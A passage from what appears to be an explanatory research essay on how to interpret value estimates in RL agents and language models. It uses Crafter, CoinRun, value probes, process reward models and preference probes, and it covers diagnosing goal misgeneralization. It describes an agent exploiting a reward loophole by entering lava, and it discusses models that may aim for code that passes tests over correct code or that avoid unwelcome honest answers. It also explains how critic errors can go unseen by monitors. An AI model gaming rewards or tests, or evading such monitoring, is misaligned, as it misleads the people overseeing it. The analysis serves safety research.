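The idea for the main test came from watching the estimate over a round. It started high and fell close to zero by about step 300, when the agent had nearly every achievement except the diamond, then rose briefly when the agent found a diamond at step 610. An agent without memory can't count its achievements, so the researchers suspected that the critic was using the inventory as a record of progress. They took one state from a fifth of the way through each round and another from four fifths of the way through, and swapped their inventories.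 If so, the late inventory should lower the value in both scenes.

| What the researchers varied | Expected result | Cases | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early or late inventory | Late inventory lowers the value in both scenes | 10,000 | 89.1% |
| Diamond and iron pickaxe | Highest value with both | 3,483 | 95.61% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe | Highest value with both | 6,567 | 87.67% |
| Ripe or unripe plant | Higher value when ripe | 1,883 | 99.31% |
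| Water in view, thirst, health | Water adds most when thirst is severe and health is low | 9,473 | 82.25% |
| Cow in view, hunger, health | Cow adds most when hunger is severe and health is low | 9,692 | 83.24% |

The diamond cases all came from the moment before the agent mined its first diamond of the round, so the result applies to diamonds within reach, not distant ones, as Naderi and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded 21 states in which the agent had the materials to make another pickaxe. Passing this test doesn't prove that the critic has learned that diamonds require pickaxes, because a critic that added a fixed amount for a diamond and another for a pickaxe would also pass. This critic seems unlikely to work that way, since more inventory usually lowers its estimate.

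The food and water results fit a forecast as well as they fit desire. A thirsty animal cares more about water, and water also adds more to an agent's future reward when the agent is about to lose health without it.

### The pickaxe that lowers the value

The inventory result separates the two readings better. Suppose an agent is about to make an iron pickaxe, which earns 1, and then has a 35% chance of mining a diamond, which earns another 1. Ignoring discounting and health, the value before it makes the pickaxe is 1 + 0.35 = 1.35, and the value afterward is 0.35. The TD error is

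1 + 0.35 − 1.35 = 0

The value has fallen by exactly the reward that the agent has just received, so the critic has no error to correct. The fall is hard to read as dislike, because the agent spends much of each round working toward the object.

The same kind of tool can also raise or lower the estimate. Naderi and colleagues found that a wood pickaxe typically lowers the value when stone is in view, although the agent can't mine stone without one. They treat this as a limitation of their method, because stone is so common that a little more hardly matters. It is still one of their most useful results for the question of likes and dislikes. An iron pickaxe raises the value in front of a diamond because a reward of 1 is one step away. A wood pickaxe in front of ordinary stone mainly indicates that the agent has already collected the early rewards.

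The swap shows which evidence the critic uses, but it doesn't show that owning tools harms the agent's prospects. An agent given a pickaxe at the start of a round could still earn the reward for making one, and it could start mining sooner. The critic would probably lower its estimate anyway, because in training an agent with a pickaxe had nearly always received that reward already. Like the end wall in CoinRun, the inventory was a reliable cue in training.

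A defender of the first view could answer that the pickaxe has satisfied a desire, much as a meal removes hunger. This is a sensible description of an agent that plans by its values. But a low value would then mean the agent has little left to look forward to, which is different from disliking its present state and very close to the forecast view.

### Into the lava

Of the 10,000 rounds, 69.0% ended with the agent entering lava. The share was 78.0% in rounds where it had mined a diamond and 64.2% in the others. Just before it stepped in, the value estimate was negative in 71.84% of cases. At least one of food, water and energy was at two or below in 99.2% of cases, and the agent still had full health in 57.2%.

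The reward makes this a reasonable thing to do. In the version that Naderi and colleagues used, lava ends the round without any loss of reward, while starving from full health costs 0.9. Even a health point that the agent loses and later regains has a small cost, because discounting shrinks the later gain. With their discount factor of 0.99, losing a point now and regaining it ten steps later is worth

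−0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ −0.01

An agent with full health and every achievement can therefore do no better than zero, and lava gives it exactly zero.

The health rewards closely resemble the shaping rewards described earlier, with a score Φ of 0.1 for each health point. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged only if the agent loses its score when the round ends. An agent that starves loses the full 0.9, but one that enters lava at full health loses nothing. This loophole may be an accident. Hafner lists falling into lava among the ways health reaches zero, which suggests that the original game deducts the score for it, and Matthews and colleagues do not mention lava among the differences in their version.

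Having nothing left to earn doesn't fully explain the agent's low values. About three in five of the lava endings came in rounds without a diamond, so a better player could have earned more. But distant rewards add very little to this agent's values, and Hafner notes that a sapling may take many hundreds of steps to become a harvest. At a discount factor of 0.99, an achievement 500 steps away adds less than 0.007 to the value, while a single health point about to be lost subtracts 0.1. A hungry agent can therefore have a negative value even when there is still a diamond to collect.

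### Why the estimates were below zero

The negative estimates are puzzling on the forecast view. If the agent is certain to step into lava immediately, and there is no penalty for doing so, its on-policy value is zero. An accurate critic should output zero no matter how hungry the agent is.

One possibility is that the agent was not certain to step in. Let p be the probability that it does, and suppose that every alternative has an action value of −0.3. Then

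V^π(s) = p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−0.3)

The value is −0.03 when p is 0.9 and −0.24 when p is 0.2. This agent was trained with a bonus for varied choices, so some of the recorded steps into lava could have been choices it was unlikely to make. If so, the critic may be right, and the negative value reflects the chance that the agent will stay and lose health.

Training should tend to correct this. When the agent steps into lava from a state with an estimated value of −0.24, the TD error is 0 − (−0.24) = +0.24, which makes the step more likely next time. As p approaches 1, the true value approaches zero, and so does this effect. Ten billion steps is plenty of time for this, although the bonus for varied choices can keep p below 1 where the difference between actions is small.

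The critic could also be wrong. Random errors around a true value of zero would make about half the estimates negative, so the observed 71.84% would require errors biased downward. Such a bias could arise if the critic responds strongly to hunger but weakly to lava. A starving agent has poor prospects even with no lava nearby, and this critic would output similar values near lava and away from it. Training would do little to fix this because the critic minimizes squared error, so an error of 0.03 adds only 0.0009 to the loss, while missing a whole achievement adds about 1.

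Naderi and colleagues report only the sign of these estimates, so an output of −0.001 counts the same as one of −0.5. They also don't compare them with estimates from other late states. If the estimate stays near zero for most of a round, it may be negative about as often when the agent is far from lava.

Researchers could settle the question by restarting the frozen agent many times from each state that preceded lava, then measuring how often it steps in and its average return. The critic was wrong if the agent almost always steps in and its return is near zero, but if it steps in less often and its return matches the estimate, the critic accurately forecast a policy that sometimes avoids the lava. The game suits this test because Matthews and colleagues made its entire state available as a single object.

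Neither explanation supports Naderi and colleagues' claim that depression causes the agent to end the round. A PPO agent's value head doesn't choose its actions, and in more than a quarter of cases the output wasn't negative. The value head may, however, have helped create the habit of ending the round during training. With λ at 0.8, as here, its estimates outweigh observed rewards more than a few steps ahead. If it underestimated the reward from diamonds and plants, the actor could have learned to leave too soon.

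### What a penalty for death changed

Naderi and colleagues then trained another agent with the same settings and an extra penalty of 2 for dying from any cause. It stopped ending rounds this way and did much better at the two hardest achievements, mining a diamond and eating a ripe plant. *CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025) had reported the same pattern in the same version of the game. Without a penalty, its agent ended rounds early once it could unlock nothing more, but with a penalty of 10 it survived longer and scored higher.

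The penalty probably made some of the agent's values lower. Without it, no state can have a true value below −0.9, because an agent can't lose more than its nine health points on balance. With it, an agent that will starve in 50 steps and earn nothing before then has a value of about

−2 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ −1.2

even before counting the lost health. By the proposed definition this agent is more depressed than any in the original game, yet it has good reason to stay out of the lava, which would now cost it 2 at once.

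Naderi and colleagues' agent stopped leaving after a single change to the reward, so the original agent's exits look mostly like a sensible response to a badly specified reward. They are not a case of goal misgeneralization, because the test maps came from the same generator as the training maps and the reward as written favored leaving once little else was within reach. Naderi and colleagues instead compare their agent to successful people who become depressed once they have everything they wanted, and argue that more capable agents will need a deeper meaning than external reward.

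The evidence about what the original agent wants comes from its behavior. It often enters lava when its food, water or energy is low. It might be trying to end the round or to avoid losing health, or it might step into lava when hungry out of habit, with no further aim. The penalty experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it involved training a new agent instead of testing the original one. A better test would put the original agent, hungry but at full health, between lava and a cow. If it reliably ate the cow and went on playing, that would be strong evidence that it had not wanted the round to end.

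## Value readings in language models: chance of success or preference?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is a policy, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. When researchers train or test a model on mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The on-policy value of a partial solution is then the probability that the model will reach the correct final answer from there. If the model gets the right answer in 7 of 10 attempts from some point in the text, the value there is about 0.7.

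Most released language models have no value head, so researchers who want a value reading train a probe, a small separate network that takes the model's internal activations as input and predicts a quantity the researchers choose. One probe might predict whether the model will succeed at a task, and another which of two tasks it will pick. People could call either output the "value" of the task, which raises the dispute from Crafter again over whether a low value means dislike or little expected reward.

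### A probe for success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes of the first kind. Their value probe estimates value from the hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of the model computes at each token. Like the critic in the saw game, the probe learns from TD errors, but the language model stays fixed.

They tested the probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They measured its AUC, the probability that a question the model later got right had a higher estimate than one it got wrong. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They then removed the probe's inputs, which are coordinates of the model's hidden state, starting with those that had the smallest weights. The AUC barely changed even when less than 1% of the inputs remained, and they called the remaining coordinates "value neurons".

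This is less surprising than it sounds because, as Xu and colleagues point out, predicting a yes-or-no outcome requires only a single number. A few coordinates could therefore in principle hold all the relevant information. The result also doesn't show that the other 99% of coordinates lack that information. The forecasts were only modestly accurate. Over four small models and two benchmarks, the AUC averaged 0.67, against 0.62 for a baseline that used only question length and 0.52 for asking the model to state its confidence. For one of the models, question length was the better predictor on both benchmarks. Once a model had finished its answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

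Xu and colleagues also looked for "dopamine neurons", which track the TD error. They split each solution into paragraphs and sampled continuations from the end of each paragraph to estimate the value there. They then trained a second probe to predict the change in value from one paragraph to the next. If the model's chance of finishing correctly rises from 30% before a paragraph to 90% after it, the target is about +0.6. In their examples, one coordinate in the fifth layer peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical mistake. They also used the probe to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each stage of a solution. With this method, three models averaged 72.3% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 66.1% with random choices.

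### Switching the neurons off

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the value neurons matter, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over four layers, ranging from 37.0% in layer 2 to 1.2% in layer 5. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left the average at 74.6%. They then repeated the test in layer 2 on other benchmarks:

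| Benchmark | Type of task | Intact model | Value neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specifically related to reward, since reasoning suffered but recall did not. Answer length might also explain the pattern. If the damage spoils 5% of steps at random, an answer that takes one step survives 95% of the time, but one that takes twenty survives only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. Factual answers are usually short, so general damage could look like damage specifically to reasoning.

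Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as causal evidence in their abstract, but in the body of the paper they call them preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different samples of the model's answers might select different neurons. The selected neurons also overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations, and zeroing those coordinates could disrupt the model regardless of what they encode. In layer 2, zeroing coordinates chosen by four other methods for finding unusually influential parts of a network lowered the MATH500 score by at most 9.4 points. This makes the second confound less likely in that layer. They say Nell Watson's independent, pre-registered replication improved their understanding of the results. They did not study models with more than 32 billion parameters, and they warn that the probes may need retraining when the policy changes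 substantially.

Even without these confounds, the experiment would show only that the model needs these coordinates to solve problems. Zeroing a coordinate removes everything it encodes, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model uses an estimate of its chances of success. The drop is a loss of mathematical ability, so it isn't evidence about preference either. Testing for preference would require giving the model a choice and checking whether changing these coordinates altered what it chose.

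### Whether "subjective value" is the right comparison

The name "value neurons" comes from brain research, where it refers to cells that represent the subjective value of an option while an animal decides. Experimenters can infer this value from the animal's choices, without measuring its skill. If a monkey choosing between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice takes each equally often, the two offers have about the same subjective value for it.

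Xu and colleagues say that their terms describe similar computational roles and do not establish a biological correspondence. On that basis, the comparison with dopamine is reasonable, because their second probe predicts changes in expected reward. The comparison with subjective value is not justified, because the value probe's target is the model's own success rate and the model never chooses between options in these experiments.

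The success rate is also subjective in that it depends on who is answering. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), using about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition, each with a difficulty rating based on students' results. They trained probes on a model's activations just before it began its answer. Some probes predicted the difficulty rating and others predicted the model's own success.

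One of their models, GPT-OSS-20B, has adjustable reasoning effort. The success probe's predicted difficulty had a rank correlation with the students' ratings of about 0.65 at low effort and about 0.45 at high effort. The problems and the model's weights were the same, but more reasoning amounts to a different policy with different strengths. The saw agent's value rose with practice for the same reason.

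The success forecast's correlation with the measured success rate also fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as effort increased, while the correlation for students' difficulty stayed at about 0.83. Some of that gap may be noise, since Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated this model's success rate from only five attempts per problem. But the gap could also mean that a success probe relies partly on how hard a question looks, which is even less informative about the model's goals than a forecast of its own performance.

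*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) describes a reading that might come closer to subjective value. The paper defines functional welfare as an estimate of how well or badly a system is doing relative to its goals. The experiments trained several language models in a maze of neutral symbols and compared their activations on rewarded and punished paths. Adding the punishment direction to a model's activations on unrelated tasks made the model describe itself more negatively.

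An estimate relative to the model's own goals would be very useful. In the level with the moved coin, it would rise at the coin for a coin-seeking agent and at the wall for a wall-seeking one. But in the maze, the models had learned to take the rewarded paths, so the two directions could track the training reward, the models' goals or both. Separating these would require a maze in which the reward and the goals differ.

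### Scoring the steps of a solution

Developers also use a kind of value estimate under another name. A process reward model scores each step of a written solution. Its purpose is to detect wrong steps, so that developers can choose the soundest of several solutions or train a model to reason better. Human labels for individual steps are expensive, so developers often generate labels from sampled continuations. They cut a solution off after a given step, have a language model finish it k times, and compute

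score of the step = (continuations that reach the correct answer) / k

Researchers call the model that writes the continuations the completer. The score estimates the completer's on-policy value at that point in the text. It measures whether the completer can still reach the answer, not whether the step is right.

Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and gives away 20 pens. That leaves 76, but a solution begins with "12 × 8 = 98". In six of eight continuations, the completer corrects this to 96 and arrives at 76, so the wrong step scores 0.75.

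Now suppose a question asks for which positive whole numbers n the number n⁴ + 4 is prime. A solution correctly begins

n⁴ + 4 = (n² + 2n + 2)(n² − 2n + 2)

A product of whole numbers can be prime only if one factor is 1, which happens here only when n = 1, so this step nearly solves the problem. If the completer fails to use it and gets a wrong answer in all eight attempts, the correct step scores 0. A stronger completer might succeed in seven of eight attempts, and the same step would then score 0.875.

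Developers often convert these scores into yes-or-no labels by counting a step as correct if any continuation succeeds. With eight continuations, a wrong step that the completer repairs only 10% of the time has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of being labeled "correct", while a correct step with the same success rate has a 43% chance of being labeled "wrong".

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, explain the problem by distinguishing process reward models from value models. A process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts whether the solution can still succeed. Training a process reward model on sampled continuations brings in the second target in place of the first. Zhang and colleagues, who belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, compared three sources of labels:

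| Source of labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Choosing among eight solutions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The F1 scores come from ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. F1 combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. The last column shows how often the highest-scoring solution had the right answer, averaged over seven benchmarks.

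The ranking reverses between the two tests. Labels that forecast success produced the model that was best at picking solutions with correct final answers and worst at finding mistakes. The comparison between the judge and the continuations is the cleanest because both were used to label the same solutions. But the differences in the last column are small, and a simple majority vote among the eight answers did better than all three, at 66.2%.

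Some solutions on ProcessBench reach the correct answer despite a wrong step. A model that the Qwen team trained on continuation labels from an open dataset found the error in 3.8% of these, compared with 38.2% for a model trained on human labels. A high score in these cases is wrong as a judgment of the step but right as a forecast, because the solution did reach the correct answer.

The difference also affects how to combine scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, multiplying the scores gives a sensible rating for the whole solution. But if the scores are forecasts of success that rise from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 1, their product is about 0.32, which is too low for a successful solution because it includes the uncertain early forecasts. The last score alone gives the right rating of 1. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for models trained on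 continuations, and that multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked better for the other two kinds.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi et al., 2025) compared continuation labels with 3,400 human-annotated solutions and found both kinds of error from the pen and prime-number examples. When a completer can't build on correct steps, the labels place the first mistake too early. This happened mainly on questions the completer rarely solved from scratch. When a completer repairs mistakes, the labels place the first one too late. With a strong Qwen completer, this error occurred mostly on questions it usually solved, while with a Llama completer it was spread more evenly.

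Their correction divides a step's score by the completer's success rate on the whole question and caps the result at 1. Suppose a step lowers a strong completer's success rate from 80% to 40% and a weak completer's from 20% to 10%. The raw scores are 0.4 and 0.1, but both corrected scores are 0.5 because the step halved each completer's chances. Like an advantage, the corrected score compares an outcome with what the policy usually achieves, which removes some of the effect of the completer's skill. The correction, together with changes to how training samples were selected and how steps near each error were labeled, raised F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1.

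Even perfect step labels would not reveal the goal of the model that wrote the solution. A correctness label records whether a step is mathematically correct, and a continuation score measures the skill of the completer, which may be a different model.

### Preferences inferred from choices

A reading of preference has to be fitted to choices. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, inferred the preferences of GPT-OSS-20B from its moves in a text version of a small grid. The model had to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. Okcu and colleagues recorded 3,194 decisions and gave each state a value g, computed from the model's activations. They modeled its choice of action as

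P(a | s) = exp(g(sₐ)) / Σ_b exp(g(s_b))

where sₐ is the state that action a leads to and the sum runs over all four moves. Fitting adjusts g to make the recorded moves as probable as possible. A state therefore gets a high value because the model tends to move into it. If the model kept walking into a dead end, the dead end would get a high value, while an accurate forecast of reaching the goal would be low there.

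The inferred values predicted the model's moves poorly. In states held out from fitting, they predicted 29.2% of the moves the model made when it had to answer at once and 45.2% of those it made after reasoning. A control experiment in a four-room grid suggests that the activations were not mainly to blame. Accuracy there was 45.4% with the model's own moves as labels and 96.0% with an optimal planner's moves. The activations thus contain a much clearer ranking of which moves help with the task than of which moves the model makes. A researcher who fitted only the planner's moves would get a very accurate ranking of how useful each move is for the task and could easily mistake it for the model's preferences.

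Okcu and colleagues then used probes for the model's position, the key and the door to estimate where the model "believed" it was. The belief-action gap is the difference in inferred value between the best move under that belief and the model's move. It averaged 0.467 without reasoning and 0.268 after it, which they interpret as greater consistency between beliefs, preferences and actions. This interpretation is shaky because the inferred values predict fewer than half of the moves, so even a perfectly consistent agent would show a gap. Okcu and colleagues caution that their method recovers an inferred preference structure, not the model's true value function.

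Experiments on choices between whole tasks have given much clearer results. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, repeatedly had two models choose which of two tasks to complete. The tasks included mathematics, fiction and harmful requests. They calculated a utility score for each task from these choices, then trained a probe to predict the scores from the models' activations. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

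Adding the probe's direction to Gemma's activations on the text of one task, and subtracting it from the activations on the other, raised the probability that Gemma chose the first task to about 99%. Reversing the signs lowered it to about 1%, and a random direction had no effect. The value head of a trained PPO agent can't provide this kind of evidence.

The preferences depended on the character the model was playing. By default, the probe scored harmful tasks an average of 4.52 points below harmless ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks 1.15 points above harmless ones. Playing a villain doesn't obviously make a model worse at harmless tasks, so a forecast of its ability would probably not have reversed. But the probe also separated true statements from false ones, although Gilg and colleagues had trained it only on task choices. Readings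 of preference and of correctness may therefore overlap inside a model even when they are meant to measure different things.

A model's choice of task can also reflect its skill. If it tends to pick tasks it is good at, its utility scores are partly forecasts of success. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 language models choose tasks and then perform them. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative. Skill might explain some of this, because a longer list gives more chances to make a mistake. The models also avoided questions for which an honest answer would be unwelcome, even when the answer would help. Skill is less likely to explain this, since an unwelcome answer is not necessarily harder to work out. This avoidance may come from training in which people gave such answers low ratings,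 but it would still be a preference in the sense of a stable tendency to choose one thing over another.

Researchers could test how far the two readings differ by comparing matched pairs of tasks. If a model completes both tasks in a pair equally often, a preference probe should still predict which one it picks. A success probe should still predict which task the model completes more often, even in pairs where it picks both equally often.

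A preference probe that passed this test would still cover only the choices researchers had offered. If a model reliably picks programming tasks over essays, that doesn't show whether, when programming, it aims to write correct code or code that passes the tests. A success probe trained on test results can't separate these aims either, because it will give a high estimate to any program likely to pass. Researchers could learn more about the model's aim by giving it a faulty test that correct code would fail and observing what it writes.

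## When a low or high value does indicate misgeneralization

A value estimate is more useful for detecting misgeneralization when combined with three other measurements from the same levels: the agent's actual return, the best return any policy could earn, and how often the agent achieves a proxy goal that researchers suspect it is pursuing. The estimate alone can't distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that is clumsy, unlucky or facing an impossible task.

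### Four measurements of one failure

Suppose researchers move the coin to a side ledge and test two agents over many rounds. Touching the coin still earns 10, and returns are again undiscounted. The ledge is hard to reach, so even the best policy gets the coin only 95% of the time and averages a return of 9.5.

One agent, the runner, bumps into the coin in 10% of rounds and reaches the right-hand end in the other 90%. A second, the stuck agent, also gets the coin in 10% of rounds but reaches the right-hand end in only another 10%. In the remaining 80%, it falls into lava or jumps against a box until time runs out. Both agents' critics learned on levels with the coin at the end, and both output 9 at the start of a round.

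Both agents earn an average return of 1, which is 8 below the estimate and 8.5 below the best attainable return. They differ only in how often they reach the right-hand end. If the researchers retrained only the value outputs on these levels, both estimates would fall to 1, but the agents would play exactly as before.

| Case | Estimate V̂ | Actual return | Best attainable | Right end reached | Diagnosis |
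|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner, original critic | 9 | 1 | 9.5 | 90% | Probably the wrong goal; forecast failed |
| Runner, retrained critic | 1 | 1 | 9.5 | 90% | Probably the wrong goal; forecast accurate |
| Stuck agent, original critic | 9 | 1 | 9.5 | 10% | Capability failure; forecast failed |
| Stuck agent, retrained critic | 1 | 1 | 9.5 | 10% | Capability failure; forecast accurate |
| Runner, coin sealed behind walls | 9 | 0 | 0 | 100% | Impossible task; forecast failed |
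| Agent that seeks the coin | 9 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% | No failure |

Both the runner and the stuck agent can have a low value estimate that is accurate. A high estimate with a low return shows that the critic's forecast was wrong, probably because the critic relies on a cue that no longer predicts reward, but this can also happen with either agent. Telling them apart requires checking whether the agent succeeds at the proxy goal.

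That success rate should be compared with a baseline, because almost any competent agent in a platform game tends to move right. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Even their agents trained only with the coin at the end hit it slightly more often than this baseline, so they may not have ignored it entirely.

In the coin experiment, deaths and stuck agents were counted on levels like those in training, but missed coins were counted on levels where the coin had moved. An agent's skills may also fail on the new levels, so it is safer to count every outcome on the same levels. Brown and Young did this in their mazes by also recording how often an agent ran out of time without reaching either object.

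Some proxy goals are harder to measure than whether an agent reaches a wall. In one game in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. The mouse trains where keys are scarce and is tested with ten keys and three chests. The paper measures the average number of keys the mouse carries, since a mouse with more than three is collecting keys it can't use. In an earlier version of this game, Langosco and colleagues saw an agent go after the pictures of keys in its own inventory display while chests remained unopened.

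### A goal or a fixed routine

Counting arrivals at the right-hand end works only if somebody has already thought of it as a candidate goal. The formal test that Langosco and colleagues propose considers a whole list of candidates at once. It compares two explanations of the agent's path τ:

p_goal(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_routine(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × η(d)

Here R is a possible goal and d is a fixed routine, called a device. The weight η is the probability given to each goal or device before anyone sees the path τ. By this definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the goal explanation than under the device explanation. The same calculation ranks the candidate goals, since the probability of R given τ is proportional to p(τ | R) × η(R).

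They tried the test in a 20-by-20 grid, giving every open square equal weight as a possible goal. A goal-seeker headed for its square but made some fraction of its moves at random, and the calculation averaged over all fractions from 0 to 1. A routine chose each move by a fixed rule, based only on whether the square directly ahead was empty, a wall, the start or the goal, and it also made some moves at random.

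| Path | −log p_goal | −log p_routine | Probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation. The scores are logarithms, so the difference of about 3 between the wanderer's two scores means the path is more than ten times as probable under a routine.

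These cases are very clean because Langosco and colleagues generated the paths using rules that imitated each kind of behavior, rather than training agents to produce them. The wanderer, for instance, moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed the memorized route.

A long run to the right, like the CoinRun agent's, would be harder to classify. In an open grid, a quarter of routines move right whenever the square ahead is empty. Only a few of the 400 possible goals make a long run along a single row likely, at least if a goal-seeker chooses at random between equally short routes. The test would therefore favor a routine even if the agent was heading for the right-hand wall. Obstacles would make the two easier to distinguish, because a routine that responds only to the square ahead is unlikely to make a detour and then resume its course.

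Langosco and colleagues add that sensible weights for the goals are generally hard to choose and that multi-agent systems don't fit the division into agents and devices. The calculation does not use the critic's output.

### Persistent disappointment

The value head's errors can still help diagnose misgeneralization. An accurate critic's average TD error for each action is that action's advantage, and advantages average to zero under the policy, so the errors cancel out over time, however low the estimates are. For example, the stuck agent with the retrained critic earns 1 less than the estimate in nine rounds out of ten and 9 more in the tenth, so the differences average to zero.

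Over a whole round, as Schulman and colleagues show, the errors have a simple sum:

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = actual return − V̂(s₀)

The later estimates cancel, as the shaping rewards did, so only the first estimate remains. For the runner with the original critic, the sum is −9 when it misses the coin and +1 when it hits it. The average is

0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × 1 = −8

which is the gap between the actual return and the estimate in the table.

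A single −9 is weak evidence that something has gone wrong, because an agent that gets the coin nine times in ten will also have a round like that one time in ten. That agent will miss three times in a row in only 0.1% of sets of three rounds, while the runner will do so in about 73%. A series of rounds that keep earning less than the critic predicted is therefore much better evidence of a problem than a low estimate is. But the stuck agent falls short just as much, and the shortfall fades if the critic keeps learning. A persistent shortfall is a reason to investigate, but its absence does not show that the agent has the intended goal.

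An unusually high or low advantage estimate, which is a blend of TD errors, can reveal a different kind of problem at a single step. Either something unexpected has happened or the value estimate was wrong. Researchers searched for such steps in the play of the CoinRun agent that failed in only about 1 level in 200. They found the false coin described earlier, a curved, yellow-brown background shape next to a wall. In another case, the estimated chance of success dropped from 94% to 85% for one step because the network mistook the agent itself, gray-blue and crouching against a mottled background, for a saw.

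With a coin worth 10, the second mistake produces a TD error of about −0.9, then one of about +0.9 when the estimate recovers. These nearly cancel, so such a misperception barely changes the total for the round. No later error cancels the runner's −9. Neither misperception lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

The same researchers also created a capability failure on purpose. They used attribution from the value estimate to guide edits to the network's weights that made the agent blind to saws. The share of levels it lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to other causes hardly changed. The blindness was incomplete, since the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to saws when the saws were invisible. Their procedure is a good model for using a value head because they used the value estimate to choose which features to examine, then confirmed that those features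 mattered by changing the agent's behavior.

The agent's policy and value estimate came from one network, so the edited critic was presumably unable to detect saws as well. Its estimate would then stay high until the collision and drop all at once.

*RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for models that estimate value in robot tasks, tests how precisely a drop in the estimate locates an error. It uses recordings that contain one mistake each, samples the estimate five times a second, and checks whether the sharpest fall coincides with the start of the mistake. It also compares recordings that begin with the same failure, after which the robot continues the error, recovers, or tries to recover and fails. The estimate should fall during the initial failure and should not rise overall while the error continues. A model that can't distinguish these cases might count an attempt to recover as a successful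 recovery.

### Errors that hide each other

Calculating a TD error requires the reward, which may not be measured after deployment. In the coin game, touching the coin and falling into lava both end the round, so no further reward is possible and the value estimate drops to zero either way. A monitoring program that records only the value estimates could not distinguish the two, and people would have to check at least a sample of rounds to find out which had happened.

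Even when rewards are recorded, a critic's estimates can be consistent with one another and all be wrong. If e(s) is the critic's error in state s, the average TD error under the policy is

E[δ] = γE[e(s′)] − e(s)

so errors of the same sign in neighboring states mostly cancel. If every estimate is 8 too high and γ is 0.999, the average TD error is 0.999 × 8 − 8, or −0.008. Anyone who looked at single steps would think this critic was nearly perfect.

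In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) analyze this cancellation for action values. With γ at 0.99, estimates that are all 100 too high produce one-step errors of the same size as estimates that are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low. They also trained value functions on a million steps of the policy's own play. Directly minimizing the one-step errors made them smaller than an iterative method did, but the resulting values were less accurate on average.

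Missing data makes the problem worse. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the data omits a step that matters to the policy's future, infinitely many wrong value functions can fit the remaining steps with no error.

In the coin game, the missing step could be the end of the round. Suppose the runner is jumping against the right-hand wall, there is no coin, and the critic outputs 10 at every step. Each TD error is then

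0.999 × 10 − 10 = −0.01

If this goes on for 900 steps and the round then ends without a reward, the last TD error is −10. After discounting, the small errors add up to about −5.9 and the last one contributes about −4.1, for a total of −10. A record that stopped just before the time limit would contain only errors of −0.01, even though the critic had been predicting a coin that the runner would never touch. Some training programs also leave out the final −10 because they treat a time limit as an interruption and use the critic's estimate of the last state's value in place of the missing future rewards.

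Comparing the return from a completed round with the estimate at its start avoids most of these problems, because errors in the intermediate estimates don't affect the comparison.

### Regret

Disappointment compares the agent's return with the critic's forecast. Regret compares it with the best return that any policy could have earned in the same level θ:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V^π′(θ) − V^π(θ)

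The runner's regret is 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 with either critic. When walls seal off the coin, the runner's regret is 0 − 0 = 0, although the original critic's forecast is wrong by 9. Regret therefore distinguishes a task that the agent failed from one that no agent could have completed.

A large negative surprise can also occur when regret is zero. In the original saw game, an agent that always jumps has a value of 9 and hits the saw one time in ten. Each collision produces a large negative surprise, but no policy does better on average, so the agent's regret is zero.

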